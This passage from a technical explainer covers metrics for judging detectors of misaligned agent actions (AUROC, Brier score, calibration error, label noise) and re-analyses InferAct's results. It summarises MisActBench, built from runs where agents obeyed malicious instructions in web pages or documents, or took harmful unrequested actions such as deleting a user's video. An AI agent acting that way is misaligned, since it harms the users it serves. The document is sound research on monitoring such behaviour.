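AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the share of misaligned–aligned pairs in which the misaligned action scores higher, with ties counted as half. The curve plots the share of misaligned actions scoring above a threshold against the share of aligned actions scoring above it, as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The example has 14 × 86 = 1,204 pairs. The misaligned action scores higher in 936 and ties in 252, so AUROC is (936 + 126)/1,204 = 0.88. The constant detector has an AUROC of 0.5 because all its pairs tie.

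PR-AUC is the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are misaligned, and recall is the share of misaligned actions that the detector flags. If the detector flags only the actions with high scores, recall is 12/14 (0.86) and precision is 0.60. Flagging everything raises recall to 1 and lowers precision to 0.14. Weighting the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there gives a PR-AUC of 0.86 × 0.60 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.53. The constant detector gets 0.14, which is the base rate, so a PR-AUC means little without the base rate.

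Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so neither reflects calibration. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that no strictly increasing change of the scores can alter AUROC. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, can change AUROC slightly because it may turn different scores into ties.

If a team can review only fifty actions a day and picks those with the highest scores, only the ranking matters. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) recommend AUROC and PR-AUC when decisions share a quota like this but its size isn't known in advance. Software that decides separately whether to block each action needs an actual probability.

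### When to stop an action

Let *c*_FA be the cost of a false alarm, which is stopping an aligned action, and *c*_miss the cost of letting a misaligned action through. Correct decisions cost nothing. If an action is misaligned with probability *p*, stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) · *c*_FA, and letting it through has an expected cost of *p* · *c*_miss. Stopping is cheaper if

*p* > *c*_FA / (*c*_FA + *c*_miss).

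This rule gave the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.05 for blocking actions in the example. At 0.05, a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and software that treats the scores as probabilities blocks all 80 low-scored actions. If each false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the 78 false alarms add up to a loss of 78, while letting all 80 actions through would have meant two misses and a loss of 2 × 19 = 38.

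The total cost over all 100 actions depends on the ratio of the two costs. "Recalibrated" here means the same detector with scores of 0.025 and 0.60:

| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Detector | Recalibrated | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 0.05 | 86 | 46 | 86 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.17 | 18 | 18 | 70 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 34 | 14 | 14 |

At 19 to 1 the detector is no better than the constant, since both stop every action. At 5 to 1 it avoids three quarters of the loss, and its miscalibration does no harm. In the last row it does worse than the constant, because it stops 20 actions that the software should have let through. The recalibrated detector is never worse than either. Ferrer and Ramos give the general reason, which is that treating calibrated scores as true probabilities leads to the best decisions possible from those scores.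 If the threshold is above the highest score a detector gives, the detector misses every misaligned action.

Software should apply this rule, because language models seem bad at applying it themselves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let ten models answer or skip very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and a skipped one earned 0, so a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). The prompt stated the penalty, but the models answered almost every question even when λ was 100.

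When Wang and colleagues themselves applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence, every model lost fewer points. Yet with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models still averaged below 0, the score for skipping every question. Their confidence was far too high. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, had a mean confidence of 0.89 and an ECE of 0.50. These models were judging their own answers, not an agent's actions, but an equally overconfident detector would lose points in the same way.

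### The Brier score as an average cost

Developers often don't know the cost ratio when they test a detector. They can average the cost over many ratios instead, and the Brier score turns out to be such an average. For each threshold *t* between 0 and 1, let a false alarm cost 2*t* and a miss 2(1 − *t*), which makes *t* the correct threshold for those costs. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, prove that the average cost per action, with all values of *t* equally likely, is exactly the Brier score. (If the two costs sum to 1 instead of 2, the average is half the Brier score.)

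The example confirms this:

- For thresholds below 0.10 the detector stops everything, and its 86 false alarms contribute 0.0086 to the average.
- Between 0.10 and 0.90 it makes 8 false alarms and 2 misses, which contribute 0.0800.
- Above 0.90 it lets everything through, and the 14 misses contribute 0.0014.

The sum is 0.090. Log loss is also an average over cost ratios, but Flores and colleagues show that it weights each threshold *t* by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), so a threshold of 0.05 gets about five times the weight of one of 0.50.

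Averaging over every cost ratio is also the main weakness of the Brier score. Flores and colleagues discuss an objection from medicine that the average includes cost ratios no doctor would find plausible. The same objection applies to agents. If a developer is sure that a miss is 9 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold lies between 0.05 and 0.10. Within that range, the average cost is 0.129 for both the example's detector and the constant, because both stop everything, and 0.049 for the recalibrated detector. The example detector's advantage over the constant on the full Brier score, 0.090 against 0.1204, comes entirely from cost ratios that this developer has ruled out.

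Flores and colleagues propose versions of the Brier score and log loss that average only over a plausible range of decision thresholds, and they have released software to compute them. A developer could choose a range that makes the detector look good, so the range should be fixed before the test.

### One score or several

Researchers seldom report proper scores for yes-or-no classifiers. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and AUROC was the most common at the third. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used log loss.

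Ferrer and Ramos argue for reporting one proper score and leaving calibration out of the evaluation. Papers that report ECE usually add accuracy or AUROC, since ECE doesn't measure discrimination. But if one detector has the lower ECE and another the higher AUROC, a developer can't determine from those two metrics which to deploy. A proper score allows that choice because it combines calibration and discrimination according to their effect on decisions. On this view, calibration metrics are for diagnosing a detector during development, and calibration error has no practical use once nobody can change the detector.

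Calibration is worth measuring directly when people read a detector's scores, because a user can't work out from a Brier score of 0.090 how often alerts marked 0.90 are right. Nixon and colleagues also point out that models are often miscalibrated even though developers already train them on proper scores.

A single score also doesn't show which fault a detector has. A perfectly calibrated detector with a resolution of 0.0304 would have the same Brier score as the example's detector, 0.1204 − 0.0304 = 0.090. Recalibration would lower the score of the example's detector to 0.0675 but wouldn't improve the other detector's score. That detector would need better information or a better model.

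Separate figures keep that information but leave the choice between detectors open, and the right choice can depend on how a developer sets the threshold. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same data. Model A ranks better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.67. Model B has the better Brier score, 0.24 against 0.33. They then compute the average cost over all cost ratios for three ways of setting the threshold:

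| Threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Computed from the costs, as in the rule above | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Set so that the share of cases flagged rises with the cost of a miss | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model B is better if the software treats the scores as probabilities. But model A has the lowest cost in the table when the developer uses only the order of its scores, because they rank actions well despite being poor probability estimates. Neither the Brier score nor AUROC alone would have shown both facts.

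Among Wang and colleagues' ten models, a different model also did best on each measure. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode had the lowest ECE (0.474), GPT-5-nano had the lowest Brier score (0.332), and Gemini 3 Flash's confidence scores were best at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. The models also differed in how many questions they got right, which changes the Brier score's uncertainty term, so part of GPT-5-nano's lead on that score may be unrelated to the quality of its confidence scores.

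## How much of a measured calibration error is noise?

A perfectly calibrated detector nearly always gets an ECE above 0, because every test set is finite. Suppose a detector gives ten actions a score of 0.20, and each has a 20% chance of being misaligned. The most likely number of misaligned actions is 2, but the chance of getting exactly 2 is only 30%. Otherwise, there is a gap between the observed frequency and the score. The average size of the gap in such a bin is 0.097, including the cases where it is 0. ECE ignores the sign of each bin's gap, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel.

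### The size of the noise

Suppose *n* actions fill *K* bins equally, and every action has the same probability *p* of being misaligned. Each bin holds *n*/*K* actions, so its observed frequency varies around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)*K*/*n*). If this variation follows a normal distribution, the average distance from *p* is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. Every bin has the same expected gap, so the expected ECE of a calibrated detector is about

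√(2*p*(1 − *p*)*K* / (π*n*)).

With 100 actions, ten bins and a base rate of 0.2, this gives 0.10. A researcher who measured an ECE of 0.10 in such a test would have no evidence that the detector is miscalibrated. The table gives the expected ECE for other test sizes at the same base rate:

| Actions | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.124 |
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
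| 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

Halving the noise takes four times as many actions. The formula gives noise of 0.07 for the 272 shopping runs of Fang and colleagues with ten bins.

The normal distribution is a good approximation unless bins are very small or *p* is close to 0 or 1. For the bin of ten actions above, the approximation gives 0.101 and the exact value is 0.097. Assuming the same *p* in every bin matters more, because this assumption fails for any detector that can distinguish misaligned actions from others. Suppose a calibrated detector has eight bins with a score of 0.05 and two with a score of 0.80, each holding ten actions. The base rate is still 0.2, but the expected ECE is 0.067. Frequencies near 0 or 1 vary less than those in the middle, so the formula overstates the noise for a detector with good discrimination.

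The formula also assumes that the labels are independent and that the detector is calibrated. Subtracting its result from the measured ECE of a miscalibrated detector can remove too much, because noise adds less to a large error than to a small one. If the scores in a bin are 0.30 too high and chance moves the observed frequency by about 0.10, the gap between score and frequency grows as often as it shrinks, and its average stays at 0.30. Noise raises the average only when it is large enough to change the sign of the gap.

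### Too many bins or too few

To measure this bias, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, fitted simple curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers. They drew artificial test sets from the curves, so they knew the true calibration error of each simulated classifier. They calculated calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap instead of the average absolute gap. With the usual equal-width bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier could appear to be off by 2 percentage points on 5,000 predictions. On 200 predictions, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed.

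Using fewer bins reduces the noise, but wide bins hide real errors, as with Hallenbeck's rain forecasts. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, found the same effect in a recalibrated neural network that classifies images. They tested it on 25,000 images, so noise was a minor concern. Its calibration error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but was at least twice that with more bins.

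The best number of bins depends on the size of the test set. In simulations, Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that minimized bias grew with the sample size. Equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins, which left too few predictions in the lower bins for good estimates.

These choices can change which method appears best. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight recalibration methods for one image classifier under 32 variants of the metric, and six of the eight came first under at least one variant. Roelofs and colleagues chose among three recalibration methods for each of ten classifiers. Choosing by the standard ECE gave the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for only three of the ten.

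### Correcting for the noise

The noise is easiest to remove from squared gaps. The expected squared gap of a calibrated bin is the variance of its observed frequency, which a researcher can estimate and subtract. For a bin with *n*ₘ actions, score *s*ₘ and observed frequency *f*ₘ, the debiased estimate replaces the squared gap with

(*s*ₘ − *f*ₘ)² − *f*ₘ(1 − *f*ₘ)/(*n*ₘ − 1).

In the 100-action example, this correction lowers the Brier score's reliability term from 0.0225 to 0.0197. The change is small because there are only two bins. Kumar and colleagues, who took the method from meteorology, prove that the number of labelled examples it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins. Without the correction, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of bins.

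ECE uses absolute gaps, whose bias has no such simple formula, so Kumar and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They draw a new frequency for each bin from a normal distribution centred on the observed one, compute the ECE, and repeat this many times. The average simulated ECE is usually higher than the measured ECE, and they subtract the difference from the measured value. They call this a heuristic, though it gave much more accurate estimates than the standard ECE on two image datasets.

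The method removes only part of the noise. Under the normal approximation, it would lower a calibrated detector's expected ECE from 0.10 to about 0.06. It also makes no correction in bins without misaligned actions, because their estimated variance is 0. Such bins are common at the low end of a detector's scale.

Roelofs and colleagues instead choose the number of bins from the data. Their method starts with a few equal-mass bins and adds more as long as the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next. They argue that a sensible model's true accuracy rises with its confidence, so a fall probably means that the bins have become too small. Across their simulated classifiers, the average bias was about 30% smaller than with the debiased estimate in equal-mass bins, but the debiased estimate was better for perfectly calibrated classifiers. For a detector, the argument assumes that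 misalignment is more common at higher scores. A researcher would have to check this for a language model that merely states a number.

Another approach leaves the ECE as it is and compares it with what a calibrated detector would get:

1. Keep the detector's scores, but give each action a new random label that is "misaligned" with a probability equal to its score.
2. Compute the ECE for the new labels with the same bins.
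3. Repeat this at least a thousand times and count how often the simulated ECE is as high as the measured one.

In the 100-action example, the simulated ECE would average about 0.03 and would reach the measured 0.12 in about one test set in 2,000, so the detector is almost certainly miscalibrated. But suppose another detector gives 100 actions scores that are all close to 0.20, and a researcher sorts them into ten bins of ten and also measures an ECE of 0.12. A calibrated detector with the same scores would get an ECE at least that high in almost a quarter of test sets.

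Small test sets can reveal only large calibration errors. When Roelofs and colleagues tested for miscalibration with a 5% rate of false alarms, they needed more than 10,000 predictions to detect an error of 2%. With fewer than 500 predictions, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

Lin and colleagues also ask for a comparison with calibrated data when researchers report the largest ECE among several groups. Small groups have noisier estimates, and the largest ECE tends to come from a group whose ECE is inflated by chance.

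### Actions from the same run

The calculations so far treat actions as independent, but the actions in a run share a task, an agent and often a label. Suppose the 100 actions come from 20 runs of five steps each, and every step has the same label as its run. The test has only 20 independent labels. If the steps of each run also have similar scores, each of the ten bins contains just two runs, and its observed frequency can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. With a base rate of 0.2, a calibrated detector's expected ECE is 0.26 instead of 0.10.

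If the steps of a run fall in different bins, the expected ECE stays at about 0.10, but the measured ECE varies more between test sets because one unusual run can shift the frequencies of several bins at once.

Researchers often estimate this variation with a bootstrap, which draws new test sets from the original one with replacement, recomputes the ECE for each, and takes the middle 95% of the results as an interval. A bootstrap that draws single actions treats five steps of one run as five independent observations, so its interval is too narrow. Drawing whole runs fixes this. If the test includes several runs of the same task, a researcher should draw whole tasks instead, because runs of a hard task tend to fail together.

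Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used both methods. The agent in that study estimates at every step how likely its run is to succeed, and each estimate is scored against the final outcome. For live runs, Hathidara drew tasks. For recorded runs, Hathidara drew single steps and warned that the resulting intervals understate the uncertainty because steps from the same run share a label. The understatement could be considerable, since one of the study's training sets had 1,068 steps from only 200 games.

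Lin and colleagues compared bootstrapping whole runs with bootstrapping single steps, using 300 runs of an agent answering questions. Resampling runs gave an interval of ±0.032, and resampling steps gave ±0.027. The runs averaged only about three steps, and Lin and colleagues expect the dependence between steps to grow in longer runs. They also refitted their recalibration on every bootstrap sample. Reusing the original fit would have ignored the uncertainty from fitting it on limited data.

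Lin and colleagues point out that a bootstrap interval doesn't correct the upward bias of ECE. It can make the bias look worse, because each resample adds its own noise to the noise already in the data. Under the normal approximation, if a calibrated detector has an expected ECE of 0.10, the bootstrap values average about 0.14. Because ECE can't be negative, an interval that excludes 0 is not evidence of miscalibration.

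### The labels in MisActBench

Calibration metrics treat the labels as correct, but people can misjudge an agent's actions. Labeling also takes a lot of work. For example, MisActBench, the benchmark by Ning and colleagues, contains 2,264 actions from 558 runs, and 1,000 of the actions are misaligned.

Ning and colleagues collected the runs in two ways. They ran agents on four existing benchmarks in which web pages, pop-ups or documents contain malicious instructions, and kept only the runs where the attack succeeded. Harmful mistakes without an attack were too rare to collect this way, so they inserted some into ordinary runs. A language model chose the type of mistake from 13 templates, an agent carried it out, and the researchers checked each run by hand. In one of these runs, the agent extracts the subtitles from a video, as the user wants, and then deletes the original video as if tidying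 up.

One annotator first removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty area. Three annotators then independently labelled each remaining action as aligned or as one of three kinds of misaligned action, and the majority label was used. The final set has 562 actions that follow malicious instructions, 210 that cause unintended harm and 228 that are irrelevant to the task. Annotators were told to prefer "aligned" whenever an action could plausibly serve the user's goal. They also saw a screenshot taken after the action, which isn't available to a detector that must judge the action in advance.

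Agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84. This measure is 0 if annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. If the annotators used each label about as often as it appears in the final set, a kappa of 0.84 means that any two of them agreed on 90% to 92% of the actions. At least one annotator would then have disagreed with the others on about one action in seven or eight.

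Kappa doesn't measure how many of the final labels are wrong. If the annotators made their mistakes independently, each would have been wrong about 4% of the time, and their majority label about 0.5% of the time. But annotators who follow the same guidelines and look at the same confusing screenshot may make the same mistake, which would raise their agreement.

### How wrong labels affect calibration

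Suppose that a calibrated detector gives 800 actions a score of 0.05 and 200 actions a score of 0.80, and that annotators mislabel 5% of the misaligned actions and 5% of the aligned ones.

| Score | Actions | Really misaligned | Missed by annotators | Wrongly called misaligned | Labelled misaligned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 40 | 2 | 38 | 76 (0.095) | 0.045 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 160 | 8 | 2 | 154 (0.77) | 0.03 |

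The measured ECE is 0.8 × 0.045 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.042, even though every score is correct. Low scores appear too low and high scores too high. The error is larger in the low group because it contains many more aligned actions than misaligned ones, so mislabeling nearly doubles its apparent rate of misalignment. A larger test set would reduce the sampling noise but leave this error unchanged. Recalibrating the detector on these labels would make its probabilities less accurate.

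One-sided mistakes, by contrast, can make the detector appear to overestimate misalignment at both scores. If the annotators give the benefit of the doubt too often, labeling 10% of the misaligned actions as aligned and making no other mistakes, the observed frequencies would be 0.045 and 0.72, and the ECE would be 0.02.

If a careful audit of some labels reveals how often annotators make each kind of mistake, a researcher can correct the frequencies. Let α be the share of misaligned actions that annotators call aligned, and β the share of aligned actions that they call misaligned. A true frequency *p* then appears as *f* = *p*(1 − α) + (1 − *p*)β, so

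*p* = (*f* − β)/(1 − α − β).

In the table, (0.095 − 0.05)/0.90 gives back 0.05, and (0.77 − 0.05)/0.90 gives back 0.80. This calculation assumes that annotators' mistakes are equally common at every score. Annotators probably make more mistakes on ambiguous actions, which a good detector would also tend to score near the middle, so the audit should cover the whole range of scores.

### When annotators disagree

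Annotators sometimes disagree without either being mistaken. Ning and colleagues report that their annotators differed mainly over how serious a harm was, and two careful people can disagree about that even if they know exactly what the agent did. A misalignment probability could then mean either the chance that the majority calls the action misaligned or the share of people who would.

The share of annotators who would call an action misaligned differs from the probability that a panel's majority would. Suppose two thirds of annotators would call each action in a group misaligned. A randomly drawn panel of three would then have a majority for "misaligned" 74% of the time. If the share were 90%, the panel would do so 97% of the time. A detector that correctly predicts the share of annotators therefore appears underconfident when researchers compare its predictions with majority labels.

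Researchers can avoid this mismatch by keeping the individual votes. If two of three annotators call an action misaligned, its label becomes 0.67 instead of 1, and the observed frequency of a bin is the average of these labels. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) derives a debiased calibration measure that works with such estimated averages. It corrects each bin's squared gap by subtracting the variance of the bin's labels divided by one less than the number of cases in the bin. With labels of 0 and 1, this is the same correction Kumar and colleagues use.

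Fractional labels still reflect the judgment of one group of annotators following one set of guidelines. A user with a stricter view of harm would judge more of the flagged actions misaligned than the scores imply, even if the detector is perfectly calibrated to the annotators' votes.

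## What did a comparison across three models and three tasks find?

Fang and colleagues compared three ways of producing a misalignment probability, using three language models as detectors and runs from three tasks. InferAct-prob, the version of their InferAct detector that outputs a probability, had the best average calibration, but the method with the lowest ECE varied by task and model.

The study first appeared in July 2024, and newer models have superseded its three detectors, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-70B. Fang and colleagues' November 2025 version adds a fourth model, Qwen3-4B, but gives no ECE for it. Ning and colleagues have since extended this kind of detection to agents that operate a computer. The ECE values are therefore a poor guide to current detectors, but the paper includes enough figures for readers to check the results behind the average.

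### Three tasks and their labels

GPT-4 Turbo was the agent in every run. In WebShop, it shops for products that match a user's description on a simulated site with 1.18 million real products. It can search and click. The critical action, which triggers the detector, is "Buy Now".

In HotPotQA, the agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. One tool returns the first five sentences of an article, and another returns the next sentence that contains a given word. The critical action is submitting the answer.

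ALFWorld is a simulated household where the agent does tasks such as cleaning a bar of soap and putting it in a cabinet. Finishing the task is a critical action, and so are cleaning, heating and cooling, because they can change an object irreversibly. A detector may therefore have to judge a run partway through.

In WebShop and HotPotQA, the critical action ends the run, so Fang and colleagues took the labels from the datasets' correct answers. HotPotQA requires an exact match, so an answer in different words can count as misaligned even if a user would accept it. For ALFWorld, they labelled the runs themselves, using the dataset's human demonstrations as a guide.

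The agent sometimes got stuck without producing a result. These runs go straight to the user, so the detectors are tested on the completed ones. The last column is arithmetic on the published counts:

| Task | Runs | Stuck | Completed | Misaligned | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 300 | 28 | 272 | 182 | 67% |
| HotPotQA | 300 | 60 | 240 | 68 | 28% |
| ALFWorld | 134 | 29 | 105 | 18 | 17% |

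### Three ways to produce a score

Token Probability is the probability that the detector assigns to the answer "B. False", which means the run is incorrect. For household runs, the detector also answers a second question about whether an unfinished run is on the right track.

Multi-step multiplies the probabilities that the detector states for each step. Fang and colleagues tried four ways of combining these probabilities, and the product usually gave the best Macro-F1. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for misaligned and aligned runs, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Fang and colleagues chose the product for how well it classified runs, although multiplying tends to push the score towards "misaligned" as a run gets longer.

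InferAct-prob uses the probability of a "False" answer to InferAct's second prompt, which asks whether completing the inferred task would fulfil the user's request. Like Token Probability, it adds a question about progress for unfinished household runs. Another version, InferAct-verb, returns only "True" or "False", so it has no ECE.

### The 27 calibration errors

Fang and colleagues report these ECE values, with the lowest for each model and task in bold:

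| Task | Model | Token Probability | Multi-step | InferAct-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-4 Turbo | **0.323** | 0.341 | 0.390 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.345 | 0.327 | **0.187** |
| | Llama-3-70B | 0.502 | 0.291 | **0.269** |
| HotPotQA | GPT-4 Turbo | **0.188** | 0.192 | 0.223 |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.195 | **0.125** | 0.240 |
| | Llama-3-70B | 0.180 | **0.114** | 0.190 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-4 Turbo | **0.209** | 0.432 | 0.299 |
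| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.583 | 0.499 | **0.116** |
| | Llama-3-70B | 0.257 | 0.439 | **0.136** |

InferAct-prob has the lowest ECE in four of the nine combinations of model and task, and the highest in another four. With GPT-4 Turbo, it does worse than Token Probability on every task. On HotPotQA, it is the worst of the three methods with every model.

Most of these errors are large. The paper describes Token Probability as well calibrated with GPT-4 Turbo, yet its ECE on WebShop is 0.323, an average error of 32 percentage points. A detector that gave every run a score of 0, meaning nothing is wrong, would have an ECE equal to the base rate, which is 0.17 on ALFWorld. Seven of the nine ALFWorld values are higher than that, and only those for InferAct-prob with GPT-3.5 Turbo and with Llama-3-70B are lower.

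The same baseline is easier to beat on HotPotQA, where scoring every run 0 would give an ECE of 0.28 and all nine values are lower. With Llama-3-70B, Multi-step has an ECE of 0.114 on HotPotQA, where Fang and colleagues call the method well calibrated, but 0.439 on ALFWorld.

### What the average depends on

Fang and colleagues don't print the averages behind their claim. The following figures are all arithmetic on their 27 values:

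| Average over | Token Probability | Multi-step | InferAct-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine combinations, equally weighted | 0.309 | 0.307 | **0.228** |
| All nine, weighted by completed runs | 0.304 | 0.275 | **0.240** |
| WebShop and HotPotQA only | 0.289 | **0.232** | 0.250 |
| GPT-4 Turbo only | **0.240** | 0.322 | 0.304 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo only | 0.374 | 0.317 | **0.181** |
| Llama-3-70B only | 0.313 | 0.281 | **0.198** |

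The claim holds whether the average is weighted equally or by completed runs. But it depends heavily on ALFWorld, which has the fewest runs. Without ALFWorld, Multi-step has the lowest average, at 0.232 compared with 0.250 for InferAct-prob.

ALFWorld also accounts for about two thirds (68%) of InferAct-prob's lead over Token Probability. Nearly all of that comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, where Token Probability has an ECE of 0.583 and InferAct-prob has 0.116. Without GPT-3.5 Turbo on ALFWorld, the lead falls from 0.081 to 0.033.

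With GPT-4 Turbo, Token Probability has a lower ECE than InferAct on all three tasks, so a developer using that model would have chosen badly by following the overall average. Token Probability is also cheaper, at $0.0021 per WebShop run with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with $0.0122 for InferAct, as measured by Fang and colleagues.

The paper also describes InferAct-prob's calibration as consistent, which the table partly supports. Its ECE ranges from 0.116 to 0.390, a narrower range than Multi-step's (0.114 to 0.499) or Token Probability's (0.180 to 0.583). But with GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ECE is twice as high on HotPotQA as on ALFWorld.

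### Noise and missing details

ALFWorld strongly affects the average but has only 105 runs. By the approximation for equally filled bins, a perfectly calibrated detector would have an expected ECE of about 0.09 on 105 runs with ten bins, and about 0.04 with two. InferAct-prob's 0.116 with GPT-3.5 Turbo would therefore be weak evidence of miscalibration with ten bins and strong evidence with two. Noise of this size can't explain the gap between 0.583 and 0.116, but it could easily explain the difference between InferAct-prob's 0.116 and its 0.136 with Llama-3-70B.

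Fang and colleagues don't state how many bins they used. They also don't state whether they compared misalignment probabilities with the share of misaligned runs, or verdict confidence with accuracy. They cite Guo and colleagues, whose version of ECE uses verdict confidence, but their own methods produce misalignment probabilities, and they call the measure "detection" calibration error. Without these details, a reader can't compare the 27 values directly with ECE values from other studies.

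The ECE of 0.180 for Token Probability with Llama-3-70B on HotPotQA is especially doubtful. The main results list 121 errors in what should be 240 runs, an accuracy of about 50%, but a separate table of Micro-F1, which equals accuracy here, gives 27% for the same method and task. The main results for this method are also identical on all four measures to those for Token Entropy, a related method that scores runs by the detector's uncertainty. This looks like a copying error, and it is unclear which outputs produced the ECE.

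### The best ranking with the worst calibration

Fang and colleagues also report PR-AUC, which measures only ranking. With GPT-4 Turbo on WebShop, InferAct-prob comes first on ranking and last on calibration:

| Method | PR-AUC (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Token Probability | 0.695 | **0.323** |
| Multi-step | 0.688 | 0.341 |
| InferAct-prob | **0.727** | 0.390 |

The same happens on HotPotQA with all three models, though InferAct-prob's lead in PR-AUC is only 0.001 with Llama-3-70B. In every combination of model and task where InferAct-prob has the highest ECE of the three methods, it also has the highest PR-AUC.

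What InferAct-prob asks the model may explain part of this on HotPotQA. An agent can understand a question correctly and still find the wrong answer. If the detector compares the inferred question with the real one, the two will match, and it may give the run a low misalignment probability. The prompt also shows the whole run and asks the model to evaluate the answer, so the detector can still detect such mistakes. But the probability that two questions match differs from the probability that an answer is wrong, and a score could help rank runs without matching the frequency of wrong answers.

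On WebShop, random scores would get a PR-AUC of about 0.67, the base rate. Token Probability with GPT-4 Turbo is barely better than chance, at 0.695. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, both Token Probability (0.632) and Multi-step (0.586) are worse than chance. InferAct-prob with Llama-3-70B shows the clearest discrimination on this task, at 0.800.

A detector can have a lower ECE than another and still be less useful, as happened on ALFWorld with Llama-3-70B. Token Probability had an ECE of 0.257 and Multi-step had 0.439. But the published error counts imply that Token Probability flagged no runs and so missed all 18 misaligned ones, while Multi-step caught 15 of them with 14 false alarms. Token Probability's PR-AUC was 0.142, which is below the base rate.

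A more recent benchmark found a similar split between ranking and calibration. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compares more than ten methods that estimate confidence from the internal states of reasoning models. Methods that encode the text had the best ranking (AUROC 0.672), while methods that model the structure of the reasoning had the best calibration (ECE 0.148). The benchmark doesn't test agents, but a developer choosing between its methods would also have to trade ranking against calibration.

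Fang and colleagues tested how much detectors help an agent. When a detector flagged a run, GPT-4 Turbo played the user and wrote feedback, for at most about half the tasks. After three rounds, the agent's success rate on WebShop had risen from 30.0% to 47.7% with InferAct-prob, 41.7% with Token Probability and 37.7% with Multi-step. Reviewing every run would have raised it to 57.0%. These gains depend only on the alert threshold and which runs score above it, so a detector could achieve them with badly calibrated scores.

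### Thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99

To turn scores into alerts, Fang and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest Macro-F1 on 50 development examples. They publish the thresholds for Llama-3-70B:

| Method | WebShop | HotPotQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Probability | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Multi-step | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| InferAct-prob | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

If the scores were calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 would minimise the total number of errors. The best threshold for Macro-F1 can be somewhat different, but values such as 0.01 and 0.99 suggest that the scores are poorly calibrated. They don't prove it, because if a detector gives nearly all runs a score close to 0 or 1, many thresholds lead to the same verdicts, and 50 examples can't determine which is best.

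The error counts are stronger evidence, because they can be used to work out how many runs scored above each threshold. For InferAct-prob on WebShop, the paper reports 86 errors, counting both misses and false alarms. Subtracting these from the 182 misaligned runs gives 96, which is the number of correct alerts minus the number of false ones. The paper also reports an "effective reliability" of 0.475, which is that difference divided by the total number of alerts. There were therefore 96/0.475 ≈ 202 alerts, of which 149 were correct and 53 were false.

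The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table:

| Method and task | Threshold | Runs above it | Of these, misaligned | Runs not above it | Of these, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token Probability, WebShop | 0.08 | 212 | 141 (67%) | 60 | 41 (68%) |
| InferAct-prob, WebShop | 0.98 | 202 | 149 (74%) | 70 | 33 (47%) |
| Token Probability, ALFWorld | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 105 | 18 (17%) |
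| Multi-step, ALFWorld | 0.99 | 29 | 15 (52%) | 76 | 3 (4%) |
| InferAct-prob, ALFWorld | 0.60 | 21 | 14 (67%) | 84 | 4 (5%) |

This assumes each threshold applies to the misalignment probability, as the paper states for Token Probability. A few alerts may also have come from replies that the software couldn't read. Fang and colleagues flagged these replies automatically and put them at less than 2% of cases.

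InferAct-prob gave 202 purchases a misalignment probability above 0.98. If it were calibrated, at most about 4 of them should have been correct, but 53 were. Token Probability made the opposite error on the same task. It gave 60 purchases a misalignment probability of 0.08 or less, so at most about 5 of them should have been wrong, but 41 were. About two thirds of purchases were wrong on either side of its threshold, so the threshold didn't separate correct purchases from wrong ones.

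Multi-step's scores on ALFWorld are badly miscalibrated, but a threshold of 0.99 is still useful. About half of the household runs it scored above 0.99 were misaligned, compared with 4% of the rest. A user who knew these frequencies could make good use of its alerts, but one who took the scores literally would expect almost no false alarms.

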